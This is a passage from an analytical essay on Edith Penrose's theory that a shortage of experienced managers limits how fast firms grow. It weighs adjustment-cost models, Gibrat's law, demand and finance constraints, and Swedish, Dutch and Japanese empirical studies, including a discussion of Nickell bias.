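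If the firm keeps growing at the same rate, the owners' income also grows at g. They discount future income at the rate r, which means that they regard a dollar next year as worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today. The standard formula for a steadily growing income gives the value of each dollar of capital as

(π − g − ag²/2)/(r − g)

so long as g is less than r. Faster growth reduces the numerator, because the owners receive less now. It also reduces the denominator, which raises the value, because their income grows faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the growth rate that makes the firm most valuable:

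g = r − √(r² − 2(π − r)/a)

Suppose r is 10% and π is 13%. With a = 10, the curve in the table above, the best growth rate is 3.7% a year. Each dollar of capital is then worth about $1.37, compared with $1.30 if the firm did not grow. With a = 7, the best rate is 6.2%. A firm with a = 10 that tried to grow at 6.2% would be worth only $1.28 per dollar of capital, less than if it did not grow.

A modest fall in the cost of growing faster can therefore raise growth a lot. Cutting a by 30%, from 10 to 7, raises the best growth rate by about two-thirds. If mentoring were the only source of the cost, a would be proportional to τ², and shortening each newcomer's training by about a sixth would be enough to cut a by 30%.

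As a falls towards 6, the best growth rate rises towards 10%, the rate at which the owners discount the future. Below 6 there is no best growth rate. With a = 5, for instance, the firm could grow at almost 10% a year for ever and still pay its owners about half a cent a year on each dollar of capital. The value of that income increases without limit as the growth rate approaches 10%. No real firm is worth an infinite amount, so when growth is this cheap, the limit that matters must be something outside the model rather than managers. The firm might run out of customers or lenders, or competition might reduce what it earns on each dollar.

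### What the cost curve gains and loses

The cost curve is easier to test than Penrose's verbal argument. In the example, the best growth rate is the one that makes the cost of adding another dollar of capital, 1 + ag, equal to the value of a dollar of capital in the firm. Lucas and Prescott derived a similar result for their industry, in which investment per unit of capital rises with the price that securities markets put on that capital. Economists can observe both the investment and the price. Jovanovic (2025), in *Robert Lucas’s Models of Firm Size Distributions and Investment*, calls Lucas's papers on investment, valuation and growth essential references that have inspired many later studies.

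Economists who estimated equations on this basis got disappointing results, however, and many turned to other kinds of adjustment cost, such as a fixed cost that a firm pays whenever it makes any change. A firm with a large fixed cost does better to expand in one jump than in several small steps, which is the opposite of what a convex cost implies.

The cost curve is also more general, since economists can use it for factories, research or roads without knowing much about any of them. But it is general because it leaves out why speed is costly. The number a could reflect limits on experienced managers' time, late deliveries of machinery or a shortage of electricians. A company that wants to grow faster would need to know which, because training managers more quickly won't make machinery arrive sooner.

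Even the size of the cost is hard to infer from growth alone. In the example, a firm with π = 13% and a = 15 grows at about 2.3% a year. So does a firm with π = 12% and a = 10, which has worse opportunities but a lower cost of speed.

The simplest equations also lose Penrose's receding limit, because *a* stays the same however much experience the managers gain. An economist could let *a* decrease as the firm gains experience, but would then need a theory of how people learn, which was the subject of much of Penrose's book. The adjustment cost is zero when *g* is zero, so the equations make not growing the cheapest choice and leave out the push to grow that Penrose saw in managers with time to spare.

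The adjustment cost in these equations also depends only on how fast the firm is growing now, not on whether it grew at 2% or 20% the year before. If its opportunities stay the same, a firm that has just doubled in size can grow next year at the same percentage cost as one that has not grown at all. In Penrose's account, the firm that doubled would probably have to slow down, like the retail chain that opened 16 shops in a year.

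## The sceptics' case: chance, demand and finance

If experienced managers set the pace of growth, a firm's growth over the last few years should help predict its growth in the next. Economists who have studied large numbers of firms have mostly found little such pattern. Sceptics conclude that a firm's growth rate usually depends on luck, demand, finance and the supply of workers, and seldom on its managers.

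### Gibrat's law

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, a firm with 10,000 employees is as likely to grow by 20% in a year as one with 100. In the strict version, each year's growth is also independent of the previous year's, so a firm's size changes by a random percentage each year.

Suppose that 1,024 firms start with 100 employees each, and that every year a coin toss decides whether each firm grows by 25% or shrinks by 20%. One rise and one fall cancel out, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. After ten years, we should expect about 252 firms to be back at 100 employees and about 56 to have at least 381. One firm, with ten lucky tosses, should have 931, and another should have only 11. The largest firm's managers are no better than any other firm's, and it is as likely as any other firm to shrink in the eleventh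 year. Even so, a visitor would probably find something to admire in how it trained its managers.

Economists usually test the law with the equation

log S(this year) = α + β log S(last year) + ε,

where S is the firm's size and ε is a random term. If β is 1, large and small firms grow at the same percentage rate on average. If β is below 1, large firms grow more slowly. Knudsen, Levinthal and Winter (2017), in *Systematic Differences and Random Rates*, judge the law to be a good description of real firms, although young and small ones tend to grow faster than it implies.

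Penrose could accept a β of 1, since she did not think size by itself slows a firm down, but the random term is a problem for her.

### Geroski's objection

Paul Geroski, an economist at London Business School, reviewed decades of this research in a 1999 survey, *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice*. He concluded that the size of firms roughly follows a random walk, in which past changes do not help predict the next one. He found that most of several obvious explanations of growth were inconsistent with the data, including the resource-based theory of the firm. That theory, which grew partly out of Penrose's book, attributes a firm's success to lasting advantages in what it owns and knows.

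Penrose's argument predicts that a firm's growth in one period affects its growth in the next, which would not happen if growth were a random walk. A firm that expands too fast to train its newcomers should grow more slowly afterwards. A firm that plans more carefully should spread a large expansion over several years, so that one year of growth is followed by another. These two effects work in opposite directions, however, so they could partly cancel out in an average across many firms.

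Geroski (2005), in *Understanding the implications of empirical work on corporate growth rates*, argued that random growth is compatible with theories in which firms make sensible decisions. He reviewed standard models of how firms choose their output, learn, compete in research and diversify, and found that they imply near-random growth. In the simplest case, a firm produces the most profitable amount given what it knows about demand and costs. It changes that amount only when demand or costs change, so if nobody can foresee those changes, nobody can foresee the firm's growth either. Standard theory can therefore explain the randomness without managerial limits, whereas Geroski found Penrose effects "not easy to reconcile" with the evidence.

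Alex Coad and Werner Hölzl, in their survey *Firm Growth: Empirical Analysis*, also report that growth rates persist only weakly from year to year. This counts against the view that an experienced team is the main source of growth. Such a team takes years to build and usually lasts for years, so a firm with one should grow faster than its rivals for a long time.

### Firms that differ but grow at random

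Some firms have lower costs and higher profits than their competitors year after year, yet they do not seem to keep growing faster. Knudsen and his co-authors came to call this "Geroski's paradox", and they built a computer model of an industry to resolve it.

In each period of the model, ten potential firms draw a cost per unit at random, and those whose cost is below the market price enter. Each firm works out how much it would like to produce, then moves its output a fixed fraction of the way towards that amount. Its cost per unit also drifts up or down at random, and it leaves the industry if that cost rises above the price. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 periods each for every combination of settings.

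A low-cost firm in this industry stops expanding before it has taken the whole market, because selling more would lower the price of everything it sells. With the model's usual settings and a market price of 0.40, a firm with a unit cost of 0.30 aims to produce 62.5 units and a firm with a cost of 0.36 aims for 25. The lower-cost firm grows faster until both reach their targets. After that, its market share is two and a half times the other's, but it has no more reason to grow, and further growth comes mainly from random changes in costs.

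Lasting differences between firms should therefore affect growth rates while an industry is young but have little effect later. Knudsen and his co-authors point out that studies of firm growth often miss an industry's early years. They compared their results with data on 322 industries over 35 years and found similar changes in the spread of firm sizes as industries matured. This supports their argument, but only indirectly, because it does not show that the better firms in those industries grew faster at first.

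### Demand

The low-cost firm in the model stops growing because of its market, and would gain nothing by producing more even if it had managers to spare. P. W. S. Andrews had this kind of limit in mind in 1961 when he complained that Penrose's theory lacked generalizations about firms' "economic environment". Pitelis observes that most economists went on to study firms as Andrews preferred, by analysing the structure of their markets.

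If demand limits how fast firms grow, we should see patterns that Penrose's argument does not imply. Firms that sell to the same customers should speed up and slow down together, regardless of the training each has done. A firm that wins a large new contract should be able to expand straight away, even if it grew quickly the year before. A firm with managers to spare but no new orders should stay the same size.

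Penrose would have expected that last firm to look for another product to make. Andrews's objection is strongest where this is hard. A cement works in a small region may have excellent managers who know nothing about any other business, and people in the region will buy only so much cement. But a software company with the same number of idle managers might find a new market within a year. So how much demand limits growth depends partly on how useful a firm's knowledge is in other businesses, which was one of Penrose's subjects.

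### Finance

A firm usually has to pay for new buildings, stock and staff before they earn anything. If it cannot borrow, it can grow only as fast as its profits allow, as in Marris's equation g = αp. Its growth should then rise and fall with its profits and with banks' willingness to lend. The clearest test would be a firm that unexpectedly received cheap money while its managers and customers stayed the same. If finance had been holding it back, it would expand at once. Penrose's retail chain would still open only eight new shops a year, because it had managers for no more than that.

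The European Central Bank (ECB) regularly asks euro-area firms about such problems. In the second-quarter round of its *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* (2026), firms scored possible limits on their production from one to ten, and the ECB counted a score of seven or more as a major concern.

| Concern | Share of firms calling it major |
|---|---|
| Production and labour costs | 61% |
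| Availability of skilled labour | 59% |
| Finding customers | 50% |
| Competition | 42% |
| Access to finance | 25% |

Finance comes last on this list. Only 5% of firms for which bank loans were relevant had met an obstacle such as a rejection, an offer that was too small or too expensive, or a fear of rejection that stopped them from applying. The most common reason for not applying was already having enough money of their own.

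These answers support the sceptics much more on demand than on finance, at least for Europe in 2026. They are less useful for judging Penrose's argument. The survey has no separate figure for managers, whom some firms may have counted as skilled labour. Executives may also be slow to name their own lack of time as a problem. Firms content with their size need neither loans nor more managers, so the averages may hide severe shortages of both among firms trying to grow quickly.

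### Ordinary labour

More than twice as many firms worried about skilled labour as about finance. A firm that cannot find welders or nurses cannot expand, however many experienced managers it has. If the supply of workers is the limit, growth should depend on how hard it is to fill vacancies near the firm. Penrose's limit would remain even if the firm could fill every vacancy in a day, because someone would still have to teach the new workers how the firm works.

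Good evidence on vacancies is hard to get, because a successful firm advertises more jobs and may find them harder to fill for that reason. Le Barbanchon, Ronchi and Sauvagnat (2025), in *Hiring Difficulties and Firm Growth*, avoided this problem using records of French firms from 2010 to 2017. They noted which occupations each firm employed in 2009, then measured how hard employers in other industries, but in the same local labour market, found it to fill jobs in those occupations. Suppose two furniture makers in one town serve the same market, but one relies on electricians and the other on drivers. If builders nearby hire every available electrician, the first furniture maker will have more trouble recruiting, for reasons unconnected with its own success.

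Firms that were more exposed to such shortages ended up with fewer employees, less capital, lower sales and lower profits. Reducing exposure by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between firms) raised a firm's employment by about 9 percentage points. Firms coped partly by paying existing staff more, which helped to keep them, and by lowering hiring standards.

The shortages did most harm in growing industries and regions and to financially sound firms, such as those with little debt. Money evidently did not make up for the missing workers, which counts against finance as the main limit and gives Penrose some indirect support. Profits also suffered most when firms lacked people for highly skilled and specialized work, which may include some management. But the study measures how hard it is to recruit from outside, and a firm cannot recruit managers who are experienced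 in Penrose's sense. Lower hiring standards probably leave existing managers with more teaching to do, so a shortage of workers could make a shortage of managers worse.

### A limit that few firms reach

Penrose's defenders can accept nearly all of this evidence. Most firms in most years are not trying to grow quickly, so a limit on rapid growth makes no difference to them. It could still severely constrain the few that reach it.

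Imagine 1,000 firms with 100 employees each. Orders fall by 10% at 490 of them and rise by 10% at another 490, and these firms adjust their staff to match. The remaining 20 could sell 60% more. Half of all the firms, including ten of these 20, can train managers fast enough to grow by 60% a year, but the other half can grow by only 40%. Ten of the 20 therefore expand by 60% and ten by 40%.

The lower maximum reduces the possible growth of ten firms by a third. It also reduces the total number of jobs added by the 1,000 firms from 1,200 to 1,000, because gains and losses cancel out among the 980 firms that never come near their maximum. But because those 980 firms are so far from their limits, knowing every firm's maximum would explain only about 0.03% of the variance in growth rates. An economist might reasonably conclude from that figure alone that managers hardly matter.

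The cost curve from the previous section leads to a similar result without a fixed maximum. On that curve, a firm growing at 2% a year pays an extra 0.2% of its capital for speed, and one growing at 20% pays an extra 20%. The cost could therefore stop a fast-growing firm while barely affecting slow-growing ones.

Chance can also hide a real limit on how fast every firm can grow. In one setting of the simulations by Knudsen and colleagues, firms closed a tenth of the gap between their actual and desired output in each period. When costs did not fluctuate, the correlation between a firm's growth in one interval and in a later one was 0.98 in a mature industry. With small random changes in costs, it fell to 0.07. The firms were adjusting just as slowly, but their targets kept moving, so their growth looked almost random. The model includes no cause for the slow adjustment, so late deliveries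 of machinery would produce the same numbers as a shortage of managers.

This defence narrows Penrose's claim. In the example, the managerial limit restrains only ten firms out of 1,000. Demand determines how fast the other 990 grow, as Andrews would have expected. To detect the managerial limit, economists would have to study firms with more customers and money than they can use, and very few of the firms included in an overall average are in that position.

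## Does fast growth slow a firm down afterwards?

The retail chain that opened 16 shops in one year could properly plan and staff only three in the next. Economists can look for similar slowdowns at real firms in employment records, even when they can't tell which firms had customers and money to spare. The largest tests use some version of the equation

g(this year) = a + b × g(last year) + other influences,

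where g is a firm's growth rate. If b is zero, last year's growth doesn't help to predict this year's. If b is −0.4, a firm that grew 10 percentage points faster than usual last year should grow 4 points slower than usual this year. Penrose's argument implies a negative b, at least among firms that grow faster than they can train managers.

Shen's *Economies of Scale, Penrose Effect, Growth of Plants and Their Size Distribution* (1970) studied individual plants. Plant data are poorly suited to testing for a managerial limit, because a company can move experienced managers between plants. One factory may keep growing by taking managers from another, which then stops growing. Tan and Mahoney reviewed the tests available by the mid-2000s, including Shen's and a 1991 study by James Gander, and called the evidence "supportive, but not robust". Later results have also varied, and in one sample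 of German firms past growth was associated with more growth later.

### Sweden and the Netherlands

Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011), in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, studied 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996. They used official records of every site each firm ran to separate organic from acquisitive growth. Their estimate of b for organic growth was −0.096, so a firm that grew 10 points faster in one year grew about one point slower in the next.

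Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated the study with 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. (The text and tables use this sample, but the printed abstract gives 128,368 firms and the years 2011–2016. Those figures are probably left over from an earlier version, because their 2022 paper, *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, covered only those years.) They combined the national business register with records of each employee's contracts to compare each firm's employment at the start of January and the end of December, leaving out people who had arrived through an acquisition.

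The Dutch estimate of b was −0.440, more than four times the Swedish one. When the researchers included growth from each of the previous four years, the slowdown was strongest after one year and then faded:

| Growth that took place | Effect on this year's organic growth |
|---|---|
| 1 year earlier | −0.466 |
| 2 years earlier | −0.130 |
| 3 years earlier | −0.092 |
| 4 years earlier | −0.051 |

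This fits Penrose's receding limit, since a firm should recover as its newcomers gain experience. The slowdown also appeared in small and large firms, in young and old ones, and when the researchers added measures of local business conditions. They got broadly similar results for profit growth and concluded that the Penrose effect is "remarkably robust" across periods and countries.

However, mistakes in the records, temporary jobs and the statistical method can all produce a negative b without a Penrose effect.

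### Mistakes and temporary jobs

Suppose a firm has 100 employees at the end of three successive years, but a clerk records 110 in the second. The records will show the firm growing by 10% and then shrinking by 9%, even though its headcount was the same each year.

The general case assumes that a firm's true growth varies at random with variance ω², and that its recorded size each year contains an independent error with variance σ² (with size in logarithms). An error that makes the firm look too large adds to one year's growth and takes the same amount from the next year's. The correlation between one year's recorded growth and the next is then

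−σ²/(ω² + 2σ²).

If a typical error is half as large as a typical change in true size, the correlation is −0.17. If the two are equally large, it is −0.33. It cannot fall below −0.5, however large the errors are.

Mistakes in counting staff alone are unlikely to explain the Dutch result. They would have to be almost twice as large as true growth to produce a correlation of −0.44. Given how widely growth rates vary in the Dutch data, the typical error would be about 21% of a firm's staff, which is hard to believe of records that follow individual contracts. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues also report the same result for growth measured over periods of up to four years. Mistakes should matter less over longer periods, because true growth has had more time to add up. Errors only about a third as large as true growth would be enough to produce the much smaller Swedish figure.

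But the formula applies equally to real changes that soon reverse. A builder with ten employees might take on two more for a one-year contract and let them go when it ends. Its records would correctly show growth of 20% followed by a fall of 17%, even though it never ran short of managers. A firm might also lose an employee in December and hire a replacement in January, so it shrinks in one year and grows in the next. Half of the Dutch observations come from firms with fewer than about 11 employees, where one person changes the size of the firm by 9% or more.

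A rebound after a bad year also makes b negative. A firm that loses a fifth of its staff in a recession and then hires them back affects the estimate as much as one that expands by a fifth and then pauses. In more than a third of the Dutch observations, the firm had no organic growth that year.

### Comparing each firm with its own average

Some firms grow faster than others year after year. To separate these lasting differences from the effect of last year's growth, both studies compared each firm with its own average (firm fixed effects). With only a few years of data, this comparison makes growth seem to slow down after a good year even if it doesn't.

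Suppose a firm grows by 30% in its first year and by 2% in each of the next three. Its average is 9%, so the first year is 21 points above average and each of the others is 7 points below. The firm's normal rate may be 2%, but the later years look unusually slow because the first year's burst raises the average.

A firm's deviations from its own average growth always add up to zero, so above-average growth in one year has to be balanced by below-average growth in others. If growth is completely random and each firm has T years of data, the correlation between its deviations in any two years is −1/(T − 1). Stephen Nickell showed in 1981 that regressions with fixed effects are biased downward by roughly this amount when past growth has no real effect. The bias is about −0.3 with four years of growth and −0.11 with ten.

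The average firm in the Dutch panel has 4.2 observations, each pairing one year's growth with the previous year's, so it has about 5.2 years of growth. By Nickell's rule, the bias would be about −0.24, more than half of the estimated slowdown. The Swedish panel has about nine observations per firm, which gives a bias of −0.11, slightly more than the entire estimated slowdown.

We can apply the same rule to the groups of firms in the Dutch study:

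| Dutch firms | Observations per firm | Estimated b | Bias if past growth had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 | −0.440 | −0.24 |
| Small (under about 11 staff) | 2.8 | −0.498 | −0.35 |
| Large (about 11 staff or more) | 5.8 | −0.299 | −0.17 |
| Young (under 8 years) | 2.8 | −0.539 | −0.36 |
| Old (8 years or more) | 4.8 | −0.434 | −0.21 |
| High-growth | 7.1 | −0.406 | −0.14 |
| Not high-growth | 3.7 | −0.498 | −0.27 |

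Small and young firms seem to slow down most. This may be because they have the fewest experienced managers, which would fit Penrose's theory. But they also have the fewest observations, so we should expect lower estimates for them even if all firms slow down equally.

The slowdown among high-growth firms is harder to attribute to bias. These firms have the most observations, so the bias should be small, yet their estimated slowdown is nearly as large as the average. A limit on how fast firms can grow should also matter most for them. But some of them may slow down because of how the group was defined. To qualify, a firm had to grow by an average of at least 20% a year for three years, in staff or in turnover, and it could do that by growing 73% in one year and not at all in the other two.

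The table gives only a rough estimate of the bias. Firms with many years of data carry more weight in the estimates, which probably makes the true bias for the whole sample somewhat smaller. Nickell's rule also assumes that last year's growth is the only influence in the equation, but both studies included other variables, such as the firm's earlier size, and these could make the bias larger or smaller.

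Lucini-Paioni and colleagues corrected for firms closing during the period and, in further tests, for the kind of firm that makes acquisitions. Their article and its notes don't mention Nickell's bias or describe any correction for it. If the bias is about −0.24, a real slowdown of between −0.2 and −0.3 remains. Temporary changes of about 15% in staff numbers, which is fewer than two people in a firm with 11 employees, could produce a slowdown of that size.

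One way to avoid the bias is to use instruments, as Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007) did in an earlier analysis of the Swedish data, *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*. They looked at how each firm's growth changed from one year to the next. They replaced the previous year's growth with an estimate of it (the instrument) that should be unrelated to chance events affecting the firm in the years they were comparing.

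For the 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade as a whole, this method gave a b of −0.634, with a standard error of 0.420. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.5 to +0.2, a range that includes no slowdown. The result was clearer (−0.701, with a standard error of 0.243) when the researchers used only the years in which a firm grew, because Penrose's theory is about growing firms. But this choice leaves out every firm that grew fast one year and stopped growing the next, which is the most obvious kind of slowdown. The estimated effect was also almost as strong after three years (−0.672) as after one, although a shortage of managers should ease as newcomers learn.

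The same Swedish records give a slowdown of about −0.1 by one method and −0.7 by another. The difference is too large for either figure to reliably measure how much growth slows a firm down later.

How the researchers chose firms may also have added to the measured slowdown. Both the 2011 Swedish study and the Dutch one left out surviving firms that had fewer than 20 employees in the final year. A surviving firm that started with ten people is therefore in the data only if it at least doubled. It could have doubled early and then stopped growing, but if it didn't grow early, it must have grown later. Among such firms, fast early growth will tend to go with slow later growth, even if one has no effect on the other.

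### Growth after an acquisition

The Swedish and Dutch studies found opposite effects of acquisitions on organic growth. Penrose expected that combining two firms would take up managers' time and might slow organic growth for a while. Lockett and colleagues expected acquisitions to increase organic growth, because an acquired firm brings its own managers and knowledge that can open up new lines of business. Their Swedish results supported this. The Dutch researchers calculated that a 10-point increase in acquisitive growth raised a Swedish firm's organic growth by 0.84 points the next year. In the Netherlands, the same increase lowered organic growth by 0.09 points.

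The Dutch effect became positive later. The researchers estimated the effects of acquisitions from each of the previous four years, for all firms together and separately for high-growth firms and the rest. A positive number in the table means firms grew faster organically after acquiring more employees.

| Acquisition made | All firms | High-growth firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year earlier | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.015 |
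| 2 years earlier | +0.018 | +0.031 | +0.008 |
| 3 years earlier | +0.011 | +0.015 | +0.008 |
| 4 years earlier | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.012 |

Over the four years, a 10-point increase in acquisitive growth raised organic growth by 0.21 points. The gain in later years is better established than the harm in the first. In the version that included only the previous year's acquisitions, their effect was −0.013 and clearly negative. In the four-year version, the effect of the previous year's acquisitions was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. The four-year version covers only about half as many firms because it leaves out those with too few years of data.

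The delay makes sense if a shortage of experienced managers limits growth. The buyer's managers have to combine the two companies' accounts, pay and procedures before anyone has much time for new projects. After two years, the acquired company's managers may know the buyer well enough that it has more experienced managers than it had before the purchase.

Job cuts after an acquisition could produce the same pattern. Acquired employees count as part of the firm once the year of the purchase is over, so if the buyer then closes one of two payroll departments, its organic growth falls. This would happen even if the buyer made the cuts efficiently and had plenty of managers to spare.

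Lucini-Paioni and colleagues think the two countries differ partly because the Dutch firms were smaller and younger. The average Dutch firm had about 13 employees, compared with 42 in Sweden, and small firms seldom have people who know how to absorb another company. The first-year effect was much worse for small Dutch firms (−0.114) than for large ones (−0.010). But it was still negative for the large ones, so size may not explain why the Swedish effect was positive. The comparison is inconclusive because a "large" Dutch firm could have as few as 11 employees.

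Dutch firms were also more likely to grow organically and by acquisition at the same time. When a Dutch firm made an acquisition, it also grew organically in the same year in 89% of cases, compared with 42% in Sweden. A firm that is already training its own recruits has less time for the staff of a firm it acquires. This explanation fits Penrose's argument well, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

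They also compared acquisitions by how closely the two industries were related, measured by how much they sold to each other, and concluded that moderately related acquisitions worked best. Two years after the purchase, the effect was 0.021 for these, 0.019 for closely related ones and 0.016 for unrelated ones. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.007, which is larger than any of these differences, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

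### Whether managers cause the slowdown

A real slowdown may have causes other than a shortage of managers. Lockett and colleagues thought that the cost of developing managers could not fully explain the slowdown they found. They argued that a firm takes its easiest opportunities first, usually those closest to what it already does, and then has to look for opportunities in less familiar areas.

The Dutch study gives another reason for doubt. Its equation includes both the firm's size in the previous year and its growth, and their coefficients are almost the same, at −0.424 for size and −0.440 for growth. If the researchers measured size before that year's growth, then in logarithms the two add up to the size the firm reached, and with equal coefficients only that size matters. A firm that has become large by its own standards would then grow more slowly, whether it got there quickly or gradually.

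That would be a return to normal size, which resembles the way firms in the simulation by Knudsen and his co-authors move towards a target. Penrose's argument is instead about how fast firms grow. Fixed effects exaggerate any return to normal size for the same reason they exaggerate the slowdown.

If the researchers instead measured size after the growth, the previous year's growth would count twice, once by itself and once as part of the firm's size. A firm that had grown by an extra 10 points would lose more than 8 of them the following year. That looks more like temporary staff leaving than a company pausing to train its managers.

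The Swedish and Dutch researchers counted all employees rather than just managers, so in their data a factory that hires 50 machine operators has grown just as much as one that hires 50 people to run new departments.

Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, came closer to testing Penrose's explanation by comparing slowdowns across industries. They studied Japanese companies that had entered American industries. Companies that expanded rapidly in one period tended to grow more slowly in the next if their industry depended heavily on tacit knowledge, was highly globalized or had strong unions. The first two results fit Penrose's explanation, since newcomers take longer to learn tacit knowledge and global industries require more coordination with the head office, both of which should give experienced managers more to do. The union result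 is weaker support, because a union can make it harder to change the size of a workforce however many managers the company has.

This comparison between industries is better evidence than a slowdown alone. Mistakes in employment records would make every industry appear to slow down, and there is no obvious reason for them to be worse where knowledge is tacit. But industries that depend on tacit knowledge may differ in other ways, such as how quickly their markets fill up. The test also uses the kind of industry managers work in as a proxy for how busy they are. In their 2007 study, Tan and Mahoney instead counted the expatriates that parent companies sent abroad.

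In the 2003 working paper of the same title, Tan and Mahoney also reported that Japanese firms in general did not keep up high employment growth for two periods in a row after entering an American industry. This is less surprising given that Blonigen and Tomlin (1999), in *Size and Growth of Japanese Plants in the United States*, found that newer and smaller Japanese plants grew faster than older and larger ones between 1987 and 1990. A new car factory hires most of its workforce in its first few years. Once it has enough people to run its assembly lines, its growth slows even if its managers could handle more.

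Blonigen and Tomlin also found that plants grew more slowly if the parent company had invested in the United States before. This could be because an experienced parent has more managers who know how to run an American plant, so it can open its next plant closer to full size, which leaves less growing to do afterwards. The finding would then be consistent with Penrose's argument, which at first seems to imply that these plants should grow faster.

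In *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, Gander (2010) measured managers using American occupational statistics for 2003 to 2006. He tested whether managerial resources grow somewhat faster than firms or at the same rate, measuring firm size by employment, value added and the value of shipments. The results strongly favoured faster growth in managers, which he took as evidence of a managerial limit.

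An increase in managers relative to total staff is weak evidence of a limit on how fast a firm can grow. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 employees to 1,100 while the number of its managers rises from 100 to 115. The larger company may need another layer of supervision, or it may have given more staff the title of manager. It may also have found managers so easy to train that it took on more than it needed. We can't tell from these figures whether the company wanted to grow by 20% and could not.

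In the mentoring model, the numbers of managers and other staff may grow at exactly the same rate when a firm is growing as fast as it can. If managers were the scarcest resource, we might expect their number to lag behind the rest of the workforce. Gander's result would support Penrose more strongly if the extra managers were needed for expansion itself. In that case, fast-growing firms should have more managers for their size than slow-growing ones, and the difference should disappear when growth stops.

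Occupational statistics also count people by the job they do, so they don't show how many of the managers are experienced in Penrose's sense.

Records like the Dutch ones, which follow each employee over time, could help with this. Among firms that had grown equally fast, researchers could check whether those with more long-serving managers slowed down less. They would need to know which employees were managers, and to leave out jobs that lasted only a year. If a firm's opportunities had run out, more long-serving managers should make little difference, except perhaps by helping it find new opportunities.

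## Can a firm supply experienced managers faster?

If a shortage of experienced managers slows firms down, a firm that has more of them, or needs fewer, should be able to grow quickly for several years in a row. A firm can send people who already know the company to a new site, write down part of what they know, or let an independent owner run the site. Because firms can't copy human managers, research on these substitutes is the closest evidence from human-run firms on what copying managers might do.

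In the mentoring model, sending experienced people to a new site raises s there, because the site has more managers with time to teach. Written routines lower τ, because newcomers can learn part of the job without a mentor. An independent owner changes neither s nor τ, but the firm then needs fewer experienced managers of its own for each new site.

### Sending people from head office

A company that opens a factory abroad often sends expatriates who have worked at headquarters long enough to know its policies and people. They run the factory at first and train local managers. Tan (2003) found in *The limits to the growth of multinational firms in a foreign market* that Japanese firms grew faster in American industries when they committed more expatriates there.

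Tan and Mahoney (2007) asked whether expatriates help an operation keep growing after it has grown quickly. They studied listed Japanese manufacturers that entered American industries between 1978 and 1990, and counted everything one parent company owned in one narrowly defined industry as a single investment. They found 324 such investments, but missing data reduced the sample to 118, belonging to 92 parents in 79 industries.

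For each investment they compared early growth in employment, from the first year after entry to the fourth, with later growth, from the fourth year to the seventh. Employment rose by 186% on average in the early period and by 47% in the later one, as one would expect of new factories. Their equation was, in outline,

later growth = a + b × (early growth) + c × x + d × (early growth × x) + other influences,

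where x is a characteristic such as the share of expatriates among the first factory's staff. A positive d means that investments with more of x were better at keeping up fast growth. The other influences included the operation's size, the growth of its industry, and the parent's finances and spending on research.

| Characteristic (x) | Estimate of d, tested alone | Estimate of d, all four together |
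|---|---|---|
| Share of expatriates | 0.653 (0.312) | 0.503 (0.320) |
| Parent's experience at home | 0.120 (0.045) | 0.094 (0.048) |
| Parent's experience abroad | 0.048 (0.041) | −0.007 (0.044) |
| Uncertainty of the American market | −12.946 (6.810) | −13.045 (7.074) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. The four characteristics have different units, so a larger d does not mean a more important one.

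Expatriates made up 10% of staff on average. At that share, an operation that grew 100 percentage points faster than another early on grew about 4 points faster later. With 24% expatriates, it grew 13 points faster later, and with none, about 3 points slower. Penrose's argument predicts this direction, though the slowdown without expatriates is tiny.

On average, firms in the sample did not slow down after fast growth. The estimate of b was positive in every version of the equation, so past growth on average went with more growth, although the simple correlation between the two periods (0.17) was not clearly different from zero. Expatriates seem to have strengthened a tendency to keep growing. This supports Penrose less strongly than if they had prevented a slowdown that other firms suffered.

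Tan and Mahoney also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. The result for expatriates, tested alone, would also be significant on the usual two-tailed test, but with all four characteristics in the equation, it misses the 5% threshold even on a one-tailed test. The result for market uncertainty is significant only on the one-tailed test.

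A few unusual cases may also have strongly influenced the results in a sample of 118. The standard deviation of early growth was 441%, more than twice the average, so some operations must have started with a handful of people and grown many times larger.

The estimate of c, −1.153, implies that for an operation with average early growth, a higher share of expatriates went with slower later growth. This estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.715. The two estimates together imply that expatriates went with faster later growth only where employment had already risen by more than about 360% in three years. Penrose might have expected a pattern like this, since experienced managers are most useful where there are many newcomers to train. But most of the operations probably grew less than that, and for them the result is hard to reconcile with Tan's earlier finding.

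Parent companies also chose where to send expatriates. A company that opens a plant with 20 staff and plans to employ 500 may well send five expatriates at the start. The plant will then have a high share of expatriates and years of hiring ahead of it, whether or not the expatriates are good teachers. Tan and Mahoney's equation controls for the size of the operation after three years, which deals with part of this problem, but it doesn't control for the parent's plans.

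The result for uncertainty also has a rival explanation. Tan and Mahoney measured uncertainty by how far an industry's sales strayed from their long-run trend. They argue that when sales are volatile, managers have trouble learning what works and have little time left for mentoring. But in volatile industries a boom is also often followed by a slump, and firms that hired in the boom will stop hiring in the slump even if they have plenty of managers.

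Experience abroad made no clear difference. Tan and Mahoney suggest that companies with long international experience had better routines for managing foreign operations but also more foreign operations to coordinate. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Managerial Constraints, Absorptive Capabilities and Firm Growth*, Tseng and Chien (2010) found a Penrose effect among 591 Taiwanese electronics firms, but it was weaker at firms that did more business abroad.

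### What expatriates cannot replace

Expatriates mainly supply one of Penrose's three components, personal knowledge of the parent company. They also bring experience of working with colleagues at headquarters, and they can spend time planning the new operation. But they have not worked with the local staff and may know little about the local market.

Bebenroth and Froese, in *Consequences of Expatriate Top Manager Replacement on Foreign Subsidiary Performance*, studied 260 cases in which a subsidiary's expatriate head left. Performance fell afterwards whether the successor was a local manager or another expatriate. A new expatriate may know the parent company but lack the first one's knowledge of the subsidiary and its people. Bebenroth and Froese suggest instead that departing expatriates often leave their subsidiaries in poor condition.

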